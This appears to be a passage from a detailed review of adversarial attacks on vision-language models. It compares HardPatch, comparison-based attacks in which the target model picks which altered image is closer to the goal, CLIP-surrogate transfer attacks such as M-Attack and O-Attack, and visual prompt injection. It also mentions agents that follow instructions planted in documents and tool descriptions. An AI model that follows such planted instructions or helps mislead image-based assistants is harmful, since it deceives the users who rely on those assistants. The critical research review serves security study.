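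The prompt had a moderate effect. When Ai and colleagues prepared squares for BLIP-2 with prompts from one dataset and tested them with prompts from another, the similarity was about 0.78, compared with about 0.84 in the main experiments. Moving the squares to different images as well lowered it to 0.68. A seller who doesn't know what shoppers will ask could therefore keep much of the effect, as long as the photograph stays the same. (Rotating or compressing the image also lowers the scores somewhat.)

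The comparisons are less reliable because the clean and attacked scores may come from different text encoders. In all 18 cases where both papers cover the same model, task and image source, the clean-image scores match those that Liu and colleagues had published two years earlier to three decimals. Daizong Liu and Pan Zhou worked on both papers, so the later one may reuse the earlier baseline. But the earlier paper measured similarity with Sentence-BERT, and the later one names CLIP. Any mismatch probably has little effect, since the choice of encoder barely changed the attacked scores.

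Ai and colleagues compare HardPatch with nine other attacks at a stated budget of 8/255, and HardPatch outperforms them all on every model. Its six scores in that comparison are identical to the averages in its main results, yet the paper gives 16/255 as the budget for most experiments. Either the main results also used 8/255, or HardPatch had twice the budget of the other attacks. It's also unclear what the budget restricts, since replacing a square with noise can change its pixels by far more than either figure.

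Another comparison sets HardPatch beside attacks with more access.

| Attack | Access | Reported success | Reported queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | Weights | 0.93 | 20 |
| PGD | Weights | 0.91 | 10 |
| GrayAttack | Image encoder | 0.85 | 50 |
| HardPatch | Text only | 0.81 | 150 |
| NES | Token probabilities | 0.72 | More than 1,000 |
| Noise over the whole image | Text only | 0.69 | 300 |

These figures can't measure how much each level of access helps an attacker. An attacker who sees token probabilities also sees the text and could still run HardPatch, so score access can't make the best available attack weaker. HardPatch's higher score shows, at most, that it did better than NES in this test. The comparison doesn't name the attacked model, and it doesn't define success, so it's unclear whether 0.81 means that 81% of attempts succeeded or is an average similarity.

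### Was HardPatch the first attack of its kind?

More than one attack of the same kind preceded HardPatch, which Ai and colleagues claim was the first. *Pattern Recognition* published their paper online in June 2026, before the November version, but the query-only run by Zhao and colleagues had already appeared in 2023. That run meets the same conditions because it was targeted, had access only to returned text and used a text encoder to score the answers. Ai and colleagues include a version of Zhao and colleagues' attack without its surrogate as a comparison.

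Several papers in between also claim to be first. *B-AVIBench* claims this for untargeted attacks that see only the final answer, Zeng and colleagues for black-box attacks on image-to-text models, and Liu and colleagues for attacks limited to a model's inputs and outputs. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues, who have the model itself compare two images, claimed the first search on such models that doesn't rely on transfer. HardPatch adds a narrower technique, which ranks the squares of each image by their effect on the answer and then alters the highest-ranked ones.

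### How many queries does HardPatch need?

The stated settings imply far more queries than the reported totals, because each square gets 100 steps and each step tries 200 changes, each of which needs its own answer.

| Part of the attack | Queries |
|---|---|
| Ranking the 49 squares | 49 |
| Ranking, then one step on one square | 249 |
| Ranking, then all 100 steps on one square | 20,049 |
| Ranking, then all 100 steps on four squares | 80,049 |
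| Total reported in the comparison by access | 150 |
| Total reported in the analysis of computing cost | 100 to 300 |

A total of 150 queries would leave 101 after the ranking, about half of what a single step needs. Early stopping can't make up the difference, because the published algorithm checks for success only after all 100 steps on a square. Most images probably also needed more than one square. When Ai and colleagues allowed only one, the average similarities were between 0.63 and 0.68, well below the 0.8 at which the attack stops. With two squares, they were between 0.70 and 0.77.

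The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the reported totals may count each step once, however many changes it tries. Ranking plus 100 steps would then come to 149, very close to the reported 150, and two squares would come to 249. Counting this way could make sense if the model processed many images together, as is possible on the researchers' own hardware, but the cost analysis says that it processed one image at a time. A commercial service would in any case count every image as a separate request.

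The reported running times don't settle how many answers an attack uses. One table lists 2.4 minutes per attack, and another lists 3 to 10 seconds. The second table also lists about 0.1 seconds per answer. At that rate, 100 to 300 answers should take 10 to 30 seconds, and 80,049 answers should take more than two hours.

The number of queries determines whether an attack on a commercial model is practical. At one answer per second, 150 queries take two and a half minutes, while 80,049 take about 22 hours for a single photograph. Until someone publishes a log of the requests sent, the settings are the safer guide to the query count because they follow from the algorithm. Based on its settings, HardPatch needs at least 20,000 queries per image, roughly 25 times as many as the query stage of Zhao and colleagues' method.

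## Can the model be asked which image is closer to the goal?

A search guided by the wording of answers stalls when many slightly different images produce the same text. Zhang and colleagues get around this by asking the attacked model to compare images. The attacker sends two versions of the dog photograph in one request, asks which is less likely to contain a dog, and keeps the one the model picks. The model might pick one even if it would describe both as "a dog on a rug".

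The method needs no text encoder, but the attacker must be able to write the prompt and send two images at once. Zhang and colleagues' 2025 paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, also reports experiments that use comparisons between texts to get past models' refusals.

### Why a confidence score gives little guidance

A more direct approach is to ask the model to rate its confidence, from 1 to 100, that the image contains a dog. Zhang and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model whose internal scores they could read. They ran an attack guided by the score for the correct label and asked for a confidence rating at every step. The ratings were mostly 0, 5 or 95, too coarse to register small improvements. Commercial models gave similarly coarse ratings.

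The model's token probabilities can contain information that its stated confidence lacks. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, on 100 food photographs under 19 conditions, such as blur, compression and poor light. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90, even on the darkest images, where its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%. On moderately dark images, token probabilities ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 92% of the time, compared with 61% for stated confidence and 50% for chance. The model made only eight errors in that condition, so both percentages are rough estimates.

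Training a model to state better-calibrated confidence may not solve the attacker's problem. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of Qwen3-VL-8B's written reasoning and checked whether its stated confidence in what it saw also changed. That confidence barely changed in about 64% to 73% of cases before calibration training, and in 70% to 79% afterward.

### Why a comparison works better

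Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, found that comparisons also help with exam-style questions. They asked each of five models which of two questions it was more confident of having answered correctly, then combined many such choices into a ranking, much as chess ratings combine the results of games. On 14 sets of questions, they scored how accurate each model was when it could skip the questions it was least sure of. Comparisons improved this score by an average of 3.5% over asking the model to rate its confidence directly. The gain is modest, and comparing two questions is quite different from comparing two nearly identical photographs.

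Zhang and colleagues therefore checked the image comparisons directly, again on Qwen2.5-VL-72B. On average, the model's choices followed the difference between its internal scores for the two images. It fairly often rejected a new image that was better. It also sometimes accepted one that was worse, but only when the two scores were close.

Suppose the current dog photograph gives "dog" a probability of 0.97, and the attacker tries four changes in turn. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

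| Change | Probability of "dog", which the attacker can't see | Stated confidence | The model picks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 95 | The new image | Progress |
| 2 | 0.80 | 95 | The current image | A good change lost |
| 3 | 0.94 | 95 | The new image | A small step back |
| 4 | 0.70 | 95 | The new image | Progress |

The attacker ends at 0.70 despite two mistakes in four comparisons. An attacker relying on stated confidence would have seen 95 every time.

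In optimisation theory, a source of such answers is called a comparison oracle. If f(x′) measures how close an altered image x′ comes to the goal, the oracle takes two images and returns only which has the higher f. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that comparisons give less information than the values of f, and that a search can need more steps the more variables it adjusts. The algorithm in *Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons* (2025) improved its solutions in numerical tests using only comparisons, even though some were wrong.

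Each comparison gives the attacker at most one bit of information, so 1,000 comparisons give at most 1,000 bits, far fewer than the number of colour values in the image. The search therefore can't find the best setting for each value separately and has to change many values together.

### Climbing by random squares

The changes come from *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce et al., 2019), an older attack on image classifiers. It picks a random square of the image and shifts each of the square's colour channels up or down to the limit of the budget. It keeps the change if the classifier's scores improve and discards it otherwise. This is called hill climbing, because each accepted change should bring the image closer to the goal. Zhang and colleagues keep the random squares but use the model's pick to decide whether to accept a change.

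In the original attack, the squares shrink on a fixed schedule, so early squares make coarse changes and later ones refine the result. If the first square covers 5% of a 224 × 224 image, it is 50 pixels wide. After the area has halved eight times, the squares are 3 pixels wide.

Square-shaped changes suit a comparison because the model can detect them. At a budget of 32/255, one change can shift a whole block of pixels by up to 64 colour levels, from 32 below the original to 32 above it. Zhang and colleagues describe the aim as keeping changes imperceptible, but their log of an attack on a fish photograph suggests that these were visible. An OpenAI model accepted the first change, and its stated reason was that a purple square covered the part of the picture where the fish was. It accepted four of the first six changes, and by the end it identified the fish as a human limb.

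It is also unclear from the log what the comparisons measure. Zhang and colleagues describe the model as reporting its internal confidence, a form of introspection. But a model that mentions a purple square may simply be comparing two pictures, as any other capable model could. The match between its picks and its internal scores fits both explanations. Having a second model make the same comparisons would help separate them. If the second model guided the attack equally well, the attack would not need introspection.

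### What mistakes cost the attacker

Let q be the share of random changes that help, a the chance that the model accepts a helpful change, and b the chance that it accepts a harmful one. If a helpful change gains g on average and a harmful one loses h, the expected progress per comparison is

q × a × g − (1 − q) × b × h

Suppose one change in ten helps. If the model never makes a mistake, the attacker gains 0.1g per comparison on average. If it rejects half of the helpful changes but never accepts a harmful one, the gain falls to 0.05g, and the attack takes twice as many queries. False rejections therefore slow the search but don't move the image further from the goal.

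False acceptances are more dangerous because harmful changes are much more common. If g and h are equal and the model accepts half of the helpful changes, accepting just 6% of the harmful ones cancels all progress. But the mistakes on Qwen2.5-VL-72B occurred when the two images had similar scores, so each did little harm. If h is only a tenth of g, the model would have to accept more than half of the harmful changes before the search stopped progressing.

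Zhang and colleagues suggest asking the model several times and taking a majority vote. If each answer is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is right 78% of the time but takes three times as many queries. Voting doesn't help when the model repeats the same mistake. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the smallest model they tested, kept picking the first image even after they swapped the two.

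### How often the attack succeeded

Zhang and colleagues allowed 1,000 queries for each of their 57 photographs. Each comparison contains two images, so an attacker who uses the whole allowance sends the model about 2,000 images, far fewer than the 20,000 or more that HardPatch's settings imply.

Some runs of the untargeted attack started from the clean photograph, and others started from an image prepared using three open CLIP models, which match images with text. Where the attacked model's token scores were available, the researchers also ran the search using those scores instead of the model's comparisons.

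| Attacked model | Comparisons only | Scores only | Transferred image only | Transferred image, then comparisons | Transferred image, then scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.3% | 93.0% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.0% | 96.5% | 68.4% | 71.9% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.4% | 82.5% | 75.5% | 77.2% | 92.9% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 26.3% | 45.6% | 57.9% | 71.9% | 84.2% |
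| Llama-3.2-90B | 28.1% | 10.5% | 63.2% | 70.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8% | 87.7% | 92.9% | 94.7% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.1% | Not available | 71.9% | 80.7% | Not available |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.6% | Not available | 35.1% | 59.6% | Not available |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 14.0% | Not available | 49.1% | 56.1% | Not available |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3% | Not available | 31.6% | 64.9% | Not available |

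The comparisons alone worked at least occasionally on every model. But on every model except Claude Haiku 3.5, an attacker would have done better to send a transferred image and make no comparisons.

Comparisons contributed little to the highest success rate of any attack that used them, 94.7% on GPT-4o mini. The transferred images had already succeeded on 53 of the 57 photographs, and the comparisons added one. They added five on GPT-5 mini and 19 on Claude Opus 4. On Opus 4, transferred images alone succeeded on 18 photographs and comparisons alone on 15, for a total of at most 33 different photographs, while the combination succeeded on 37. A transferred image that narrowly fails may give the search a much better starting point than a clean photograph.

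The results lack an important control, a search that accepts squares at random. The models recognised all the unaltered photographs, but 1,000 rounds of coloured squares might change some answers even if the model's choices didn't guide the search. This matters most for the commercial models, which Zhang and colleagues found more likely to accept new images. If a model accepts nearly every new image, the search adds squares almost at random. Qwen2.5-VL-3B can't serve as the control because it had the opposite bias. It picked the first image, which was the current version, so the photograph stayed almost unchanged.

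### Text against scores on the same model

These experiments show the effect of hiding the scores on an attacker's success more clearly than a comparison between unrelated methods, because the photographs, budget and test stay the same. Ai and colleagues call the gap between HardPatch and attacks that use the image encoder "relatively small", but Zhang and colleagues found a large gap between attacks that use text and attacks that use scores on most models. On Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the attack succeeded on 47.4% of photographs with comparisons and 82.5% with scores. On GPT-4o mini, the figures were 50.8% and 87.7%. Hiding the scores reduced the number of successes by a little over two fifths on each model.

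On Llama-3.2-90B the result was reversed, with 28.1% for comparisons and 10.5% for scores. Since extra access can't weaken the best available attack, this score-guided search must have worked badly. One possible reason is that confidence can change while the answer stays the same, so a search can improve its score without getting closer to a different answer. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes an attack that deliberately leaves answers intact while making internal confidence highest where the model is wrong.

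The starting point also seems to matter. On Llama-3.2-90B, searches that began from a transferred image, which was already partly misleading, succeeded on 80.7% of photographs when guided by scores and 70.2% when guided by comparisons. So the scores were useful on this model after all, at least from that starting point.

The gap between comparisons and scores nearly disappeared when Zhang and colleagues used the same idea on text. In 56 tests, they added strings of tokens to instructions planted in a document and checked whether an AI agent carried the instructions out. On GPT-4o mini, the attack succeeded in 87.5% of tests with comparisons and 85.7% with scores. On GPT-4o, it succeeded in 75.0% with comparisons and 76.8% with scores, so the methods differed by only one test on each model. The large gap for images is therefore not an inevitable result of using comparisons. Models may be worse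 at judging small differences between pictures than between texts.

### Targeted attacks

To make a model call a dog a fish, the attacker has to ask which of two images is more likely to contain a fish and not a dog. At the start, both images show a dog and nothing like a fish, so the model has little basis for choosing. In the untargeted attack, the model only has to detect that the dog is slightly harder to see in one image.

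Zhang and colleagues couldn't make targeted attacks work with comparisons on any of the Qwen or Llama models. They did succeed on those families with token scores, so suitable images existed within the budget, but searching with comparisons didn't find them.

The attack did better on stronger models. The largest improvement was on GPT-5 mini, where success rose from 70.1% to 79.0%, or from 40 photographs to 45. Clean photographs would be unlikely to pass the targeted test 70% of the time, so the 70.1% presumably comes from transferred images. In that case, comparisons added five successes to an attack that already worked on most photographs, which is weak evidence that comparisons could turn a clean photograph of a dog into one the model calls "fish".

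### Are more capable models easier to attack?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable to this attack because they make better comparisons. Results from the three Qwen models support this conclusion. Attacks using comparisons succeeded on three photographs with the 3B model, 12 with the 7B model and 27 with the 72B model, a pattern too strong to attribute to chance.

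The attacks with score access succeeded on 53, 55 and 47 photographs respectively, so the largest Qwen model was, if anything, the hardest to fool when the attacker could see the scores. Attacks without scores did better on this model because its answers were a much better guide, not because its images were easier to corrupt.

The rest of the evidence is weaker. Zhang and colleagues write that the Llama models follow the same pattern, but the attack succeeded on only one more photograph with the 90B model than with the 11B model (16 against 15). GPT-5 mini, the newer and more capable of the two OpenAI models, was harder to attack than GPT-4o mini (20 photographs against 29). Claude Haiku 3.5, the weakest of the three Claude models, was the easiest to attack, with 26 successes compared with 15 for Opus 4 and eight for Sonnet 3.7. When the search began from transferred images, the attack succeeded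 slightly more often on Opus 4 than on Haiku (37 against 34).

These results suggest only that a model must be able to tell the two images apart to guide an attack on itself. Greater capability beyond that doesn't reliably make the model easier to attack. Its resistance to altered images and how readily it accepts new versions may matter just as much.

### Later work on newer models

No independent group appears to have repeated the image attack by December 2026, and the closest follow-up is on text. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) train a small language model to write strings that make AI agents follow planted instructions. Two of the three also worked on the 2025 paper. The method again uses comparisons to measure progress, but a separate model, GPT-4o mini, makes them. The comparisons helped most where outright successes were rare. Without them, the success rate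 on a set of banking tasks fell from 36.6% to 25.0% on GPT-5 nano, but only from 97.7% to 95.1% on GPT-4.1 nano.

Over the full set of tasks, the attack succeeded in 58.0% of tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 48.0% on GPT-4.1 nano and 11.5% on GPT-5 nano. Chen and colleagues describe more capable models as particularly robust, the opposite of the 2025 conclusion. The two findings are compatible because the target makes no comparisons in this attack, so a more capable target doesn't give the attacker better feedback. The result also shows that, at least for text, useful comparisons don't have to come from the attacked model, so a provider might not stop the attack by preventing its own model from making them.

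A model's capability can also help an attacker in another way. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) tests agents on tool descriptions that contain planted instructions and finds that the most capable models are often the most vulnerable. The five most capable models carried out the instructions in over 89% of cases, while some weaker models failed to carry them out because they couldn't follow the steps. The attack relies on a model's skill at following instructions, so its success is little evidence about attacks that use altered photographs.

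For images, members of the same group have since tested newer models without using comparisons. In May 2026, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues attacked six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*. They prepared the images using only public CLIP models. Success rates ranged from 22% to 100%, depending on the model and task. Most of the case studies used a budget of 8/255, a quarter of the 2025 budget. Current models are therefore still vulnerable to altered images, but whether their own comparisons can be used to attack them remains untested.

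## How far do images prepared on other models carry over?

In a transfer attack, the attacker alters a photograph of a dog until surrogate encoders give it an embedding close to that of a fish photograph. The attack works if the attacked model's encoder also gives the altered picture an embedding close to that of a fish. Recent attacks use several surrogates at once, mostly versions of CLIP.

### Matching features

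Call the fish photograph z and the surrogate encoders e₁ to eₘ. M-Attack, which Li and colleagues published in March 2025, has this objective:

maximise (1/m) × Σⱼ cos(eⱼ(A(x′)), eⱼ(B(z))), subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, and A and B are random crops that the attacker redraws at every step and enlarges to full size. M-Attack follows the gradient for 300 steps, and each step usually changes a colour value by one level.

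Li and colleagues tried a simpler attack that compares whole images instead of crops. It produced the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success on the commercial models, because the altered images were overfitted to peculiarities of the surrogates that the commercial models didn't share.

Using several surrogates reduces this problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a speckled texture raises the dog photograph's similarity to the fish by 0.10 on one encoder and lowers it by 0.08 on another, while a faint fin-like outline raises it by 0.05 on both. An attacker with only the first encoder would add speckles. Averaged over both encoders, the outline raises similarity by 0.05 and the speckles by only 0.01. The outline is also more likely to work on an encoder that the attacker has never seen. Li and colleagues used three CLIP encoders, and using only one reduced success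 by about 40%.

Cropping has a similar effect within one encoder. A pattern that works only at one exact position and size stops working when the next crop moves and enlarges it, so the patterns that build up look like parts of a fish in many positions. Li and colleagues call this local matching. Most of the gain came from cropping the altered photograph, and little came from cropping the target. Rotating or shifting the picture also worked fairly well, but changing its colours did not.

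Older attacks made changes to images that looked much like uniform noise. When these attacks failed, GPT-4o gave a vague answer with words such as "blurry" or "abstract" 6% to 21% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 did so 45% to 76% of the time.

### Steadier gradients

Random crops also make the search erratic. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* that gradients from successive M-Attack steps had a cosine similarity close to zero, even where the crops overlapped. These encoders cut a picture into patches on a fixed grid, so moving the crop by a few pixels changes the contents of every patch.

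Their successor, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients of ten crops before each step. If every crop's gradient is a shared direction plus noise of variance σ², and ρ is the average correlation between the noise of two crops, the noise left after averaging K crops has a variance of at most about

σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) × ρσ²

With ρ = 0.1, for example, ten crops reduce the variance to 19% of its original value, and 100 crops reduce it only to 11%. In the experiments, the cosine similarity between successive steps rose from near zero to about 0.2.

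M-Attack-V2 also crops the target only slightly, because a harsh crop of the fish photograph might cut out the fish and leave only the table, which changes the goal for that step. It adds two similar pictures, such as other photographs of fish in bowls, and uses a fourth CLIP encoder.

### From GPT-4o to GPT-6

Li and colleagues tested attacks with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and counted a judge's rating above 0.3 as success. The 2023 transfer attack of Zhao, Pang and colleagues succeeded on 2% of images with GPT-4o. Li and colleagues' own attack, M-Attack, succeeded on 95% with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 94% with o1, 78% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, 37% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 29% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The "over 90%" in their paper's subtitle therefore applies only to OpenAI's models.

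Zhao, Li and colleagues used the same budget and threshold but tested newer models. The last column gives the share of answers that matched every keyword for the target image.

| Attacked model | Image pairs | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2, all keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,000 | 28% | 53% | 18% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1,000 | 26% | 52% | 17% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1,000 | 32% | 61% | 17% |
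| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1,000 | 72% | 88% | 39% |
| Grok 4.7 | 1,000 | 87% | 97% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100 | 85% | 97% | 48% |

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure for GPT-6 Astra, 60%, from a run of 100 pairs. Another table gives 68% for the same budget and number of pairs. For GPT-6 Luna, the two figures are 76% and 58%. The paper doesn't explain these gaps, but the services sampled tokens at random and the researchers regenerated some of the image sets, which may have contributed. The figures from 1,000 pairs are more reliable, with a margin of error of about 3 points for Astra.

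A smaller perturbation budget affects the models very differently. At 8/255, M-Attack-V2 still succeeded on 98% of images against Grok 4.7 but 44% against Astra. At 4/255, the rates were 57% and 13%.

People can sometimes see these changes. Those who knew that some pictures had been altered identified 42% of the altered ones at 16/255 and 27% at 8/255. At 16/255, they mislabelled only 2% of the untouched pictures as altered.

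### More signals from the same surrogates

M-Attack and its successor compare only the final output of each encoder. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) presented O-Attack, which uses the same three CLIP encoders as M-Attack but compares features from several late layers (the last 15 in the largest encoder).

At every step, O-Attack also switches off random parts of the surrogates (dropout), so the altered image has to work on many slightly different encoders. The objective rewards high average similarity and penalizes variance across surrogates. If one altered photograph scores 0.9 and 0.1 on two surrogates and another scores 0.5 on both, their averages are equal, but the variance penalty favors the second. Another term uses CLIP's text encoders to move the image toward captions of the target and away from captions of the original.

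O-Attack sends no queries to the attacked model while preparing the image. Nie and colleagues tested it on 1,000 pairs at 16/255 and counted a rating above 0.5 as success, a stricter test than in the M-Attack papers. Averaged over ten commercial models, it succeeded on 77.1% of pairs, compared with 65.5% for M-Attack-V2 and 36.2% for M-Attack. O-Attack's rates ranged from 62.3% on MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% on Grok (version 4.3 in the results, but 4.1 in the list of models). On GPT-5.4, O-Attack reached 77.2% and M-Attack-V2 46.5%. The tests didn't include any GPT-6 models, so it is unknown whether O-Attack would also beat M-Attack-V2 on those models.

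Adding surrogate encoders helped, but by less each time. On six of the commercial models, O-Attack's average success was 60.0% with one encoder, 70.3% or 74.9% with two (depending on which two), 81.4% with three and 82.2% with four. Leaving out the captions lowered it from 81.4% to 64.2%, and leaving out dropout lowered it to 71.2%. Many of the results for reduced versions are whole percentages, which suggests runs of 100 pairs, so differences of a few points mean little.

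Preparing an image on other models takes computing time instead of queries to the target. O-Attack took about four minutes per image on one consumer graphics card, an RTX 4090. That is little time for a seller who wants to alter a single product photograph, and the seller doesn't need to know which assistant shoppers use, because the same image often works on several.

The seller also doesn't need to know the shoppers' exact questions. When Nie and colleagues asked six models ordinary questions about the original pictures, average accuracy was 60.7% on the clean images and 16.1% on the altered ones. These figures don't measure how often the answers fitted the target picture.

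### Text answers that show where to alter the image

O-Attack does not use the attacked model's answers. VISTA, presented in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, October 2026), uses the attacked model's text answers to choose which parts of the image to change and gets its gradients from surrogate models.

The attacker covers a small part of the dog photograph with a grey square and asks a model to describe the result. Two further questions test how readily the model accepts that the picture shows a fish. Repeating this for 40 squares takes 120 queries, and a description of the uncovered photograph brings the total to 121. Each region then gets a score:

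0.40 × D + 0.25 × C + 0.20 × I + 0.15 × S

D is the change in the description when the square covers that region. C measures how far the model accepts the fish when the question mentions it as a possibility, and I measures the same when the question is worded to push for it. S measures how far the plain description has moved from dog to fish. The scores form a map of the image. During the search on eight surrogate encoders, regions with high scores get more weight in the gradient and a larger share of the perturbation budget.

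VISTA and HardPatch both rank image squares by hiding them, but VISTA queries the model only with covered versions of the original image, never with an unfinished attack.

The answers can come from the attacked model or from a stand-in. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used Qwen3-VL, an open model, as the stand-in. The results below are for 100 pairs, a budget of 16/255 and a threshold of 0.3.

| Attacked model | No map | Map from Qwen3-VL | Map from the attacked model |
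|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83% | 81% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 64% | 70% |

On Claude, having a map raised success by 45 points, and taking the map from Claude itself added only six more. On the other two models, even the best map added little.

Across all three models, the version that queried the attacked model succeeded in 252 of 300 attempts, and the stand-in version succeeded in 238. The difference is 4.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points if the two sets of results are independent, so the queries may have added nothing. If both versions used the same image pairs, a pair-by-pair comparison would be more precise, but the paper reports only totals. Changing the weights in the score mattered about as much as changing which model supplied the answers. With four equal weights, the stand-in version's success rate rose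 to 68% on Claude but fell to 86% on GPT-5.

Much of VISTA's success also depends on the lenient threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the version that queried the attacked model succeeded on 69% of pairs with GPT-5, 59% with Gemini and 31% with Claude. Human judgments offer some support for the lower threshold. Three people accepted 77.7% of 300 answers from the stand-in version, close to the automatic judge's 79.3%.

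The map's large benefit on Claude Sonnet 4.6 may not hold for better-prepared attacks. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured M-Attack's success on that model at 9%, while Nie and colleagues measured 42.8% under a stricter test. A stricter test can't raise the success rate for the same answers, so the two studies must differ in something else, such as the images, settings or judge. In Nie and colleagues' tests, halving the budget cut M-Attack's success on this model to 4%, so modest differences in preparation could explain the gap. O-Attack reached 81.6% on the same model at a threshold of 0.5, with no map and no queries.

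### Do shared encoders explain the differences between families?

Li and colleagues found that reasoning made little difference to M-Attack. It succeeded on 94% of images with o1 and 95% with GPT-4o, and on 35% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode and 37% without it. They suggest that this may be because the models in each pair have similar vision components and reason only in text. If the encoder represents the dog as something like a fish, the language model has little correct information to reason about. Later results for O-Attack fit this suggestion, with a success rate on GPT-5.5 of 64% with no reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort.

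A stronger claim is that encoders explain why one company's models are harder to attack than another's. The best evidence for this is a test in which Zhao, Li and colleagues changed only the pair of surrogates. DINOv2, in the last row, is a family of encoders that Meta trained on images without captions.

| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two CLIP encoders with 32-pixel patches | 79% | 70% | 59% |
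| Two CLIP encoders with 16-pixel patches | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| Two CLIP encoders with 14-pixel patches | 94% | 6% | 92% |
| Two DINOv2 encoders with 14-pixel patches | 91% | 5% | 81% |

Claude's apparent robustness therefore depended heavily on the attacker's choice of surrogates. With small-patch surrogates, the attack almost always failed on Claude 3.7 and nearly always worked on GPT-4o. With large-patch surrogates, the gap shrank to nine points. One possible reason is that Claude 3.7's encoder also used large patches, though Anthropic hasn't published the design. Another is that Claude's software shrank or smoothed images before encoding them, so only coarse patterns survived. The last row also shows that images can fool GPT-4o even if the surrogate wasn't trained on captions as CLIP was.

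Success rates can also vary greatly among one company's models. At 16/255 and a threshold of 0.3, M-Attack succeeded on 98% of images with GPT-5, 52% with GPT-5.2 (in Yuan and colleagues' tests) and 28% with GPT-6 Astra. On Claude models, success mostly rose, from 29% on 3.5 Sonnet to 85% on Sonnet 5.5. The drop after GPT-5 may have happened because OpenAI replaced its encoder, changed how it resizes images, or trained its models on altered images, but we can't tell which from the success rates alone.

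Nie and colleagues compared encoders directly, measuring whether pictures that one model represents similarly are also represented similarly by another. They ran 1,000 image–caption pairs through two CLIP models and compared their late layers with those of two open multimodal models, LLaVA v1.6 and InternVL 3.5. The closest matches often weren't between the final layers, so they used several layers. But they measured this only on unaltered pictures, and they note that such similarity doesn't guarantee an attack will transfer.

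Results on open models also show that the encoder alone doesn't determine how well an attack carries over. Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-VL2 both use a SigLIP encoder, a close relative of CLIP, with about 400 million parameters. O-Attack succeeded on 71% of pairs with Gemma 3 and 95% with DeepSeek-VL2, while M-Attack succeeded on 27% and 63%, respectively. Differences in image resolution, later training of the encoder, and the language model could all contribute to the gap.

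Similar encoders are therefore a good explanation for why transfer works at all, but a weaker explanation for why it works better on some model families. A cleaner test would be to train several models that differ only in their encoder and give them all the same altered images.

### Why the meaning carries over but the wording doesn't

The objective of a transfer attack, unlike the white-box loss for a target text, contains no words from the answer, and CLIP can't generate text. Even O-Attack's captions supply only a general meaning, because at each step the attack joins the beginning of one caption to the end of another, and the result may not be a proper sentence.

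Suppose the attacked model's encoder gave the altered dog photograph exactly the same embedding as the fish photograph. The model would then answer as if someone had uploaded the fish photograph. It might write "a goldfish in a bowl" or "an orange fish swimming in a small tank", depending on the prompt and the language model. Even then, the attacker controls the wording only when the prompt leaves little choice, for example by asking for the animal in one word.

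Matches are imperfect, and the models' descriptions often retain parts of the original image. Nie and colleagues altered a picture of a toy fire engine to resemble geese on water. Some models described geese and others ducks, and many added a colourful dock or boat that seems to come from the fire engine. When they altered a picture of a motorboat to resemble sheep in a field, most models mentioned sheep, but many put them in a truck or trailer, and several mentioned the name Yamaha.

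Keyword tests show the same pattern. On o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, 98% of M-Attack-V2's images passed the judge's test, but only 23% of the answers matched every keyword for the target. Close equivalents counted as matches, so an exact sentence would be far harder to obtain. One test that required exact strings, covered in the next section, had a success rate of 0%.

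## Can words written in an image dictate the answer?

An attacker who wants a model to call a dog a fish can also put readable instructions in the image. In this attack, called a visual prompt injection, the model is meant to follow those instructions instead of, or as well as, the user's. Unlike a transfer attack, an injection doesn't have to make the dog resemble a fish to the model's encoder, but the model does have to read the words correctly. Because the image can contain the exact words the attacker wants, an injection could in principle control the answer's wording as well as its meaning.

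The model also has to treat the words as an instruction. If it treats them as part of what the picture shows, it might answer "a dog, with some text about a fish above it", and the attack fails even though the model read the text correctly.

### Reading and following

In October 2025, *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* tested models on a picture of a tiger with text written in it. Every model, from PaliGemma with 3 billion parameters to GPT-4o, could read out the text. Only LLaVA-Next-72B, Qwen-VL-Max and the GPT-4 models followed a written instruction to give a one-word greeting instead of a description, and only the GPT-4 models followed an instruction to describe a cat. The paper concludes that larger models are easier to attack this way because they follow instructions better. But the test used only one picture, and the models also differed in age and training.

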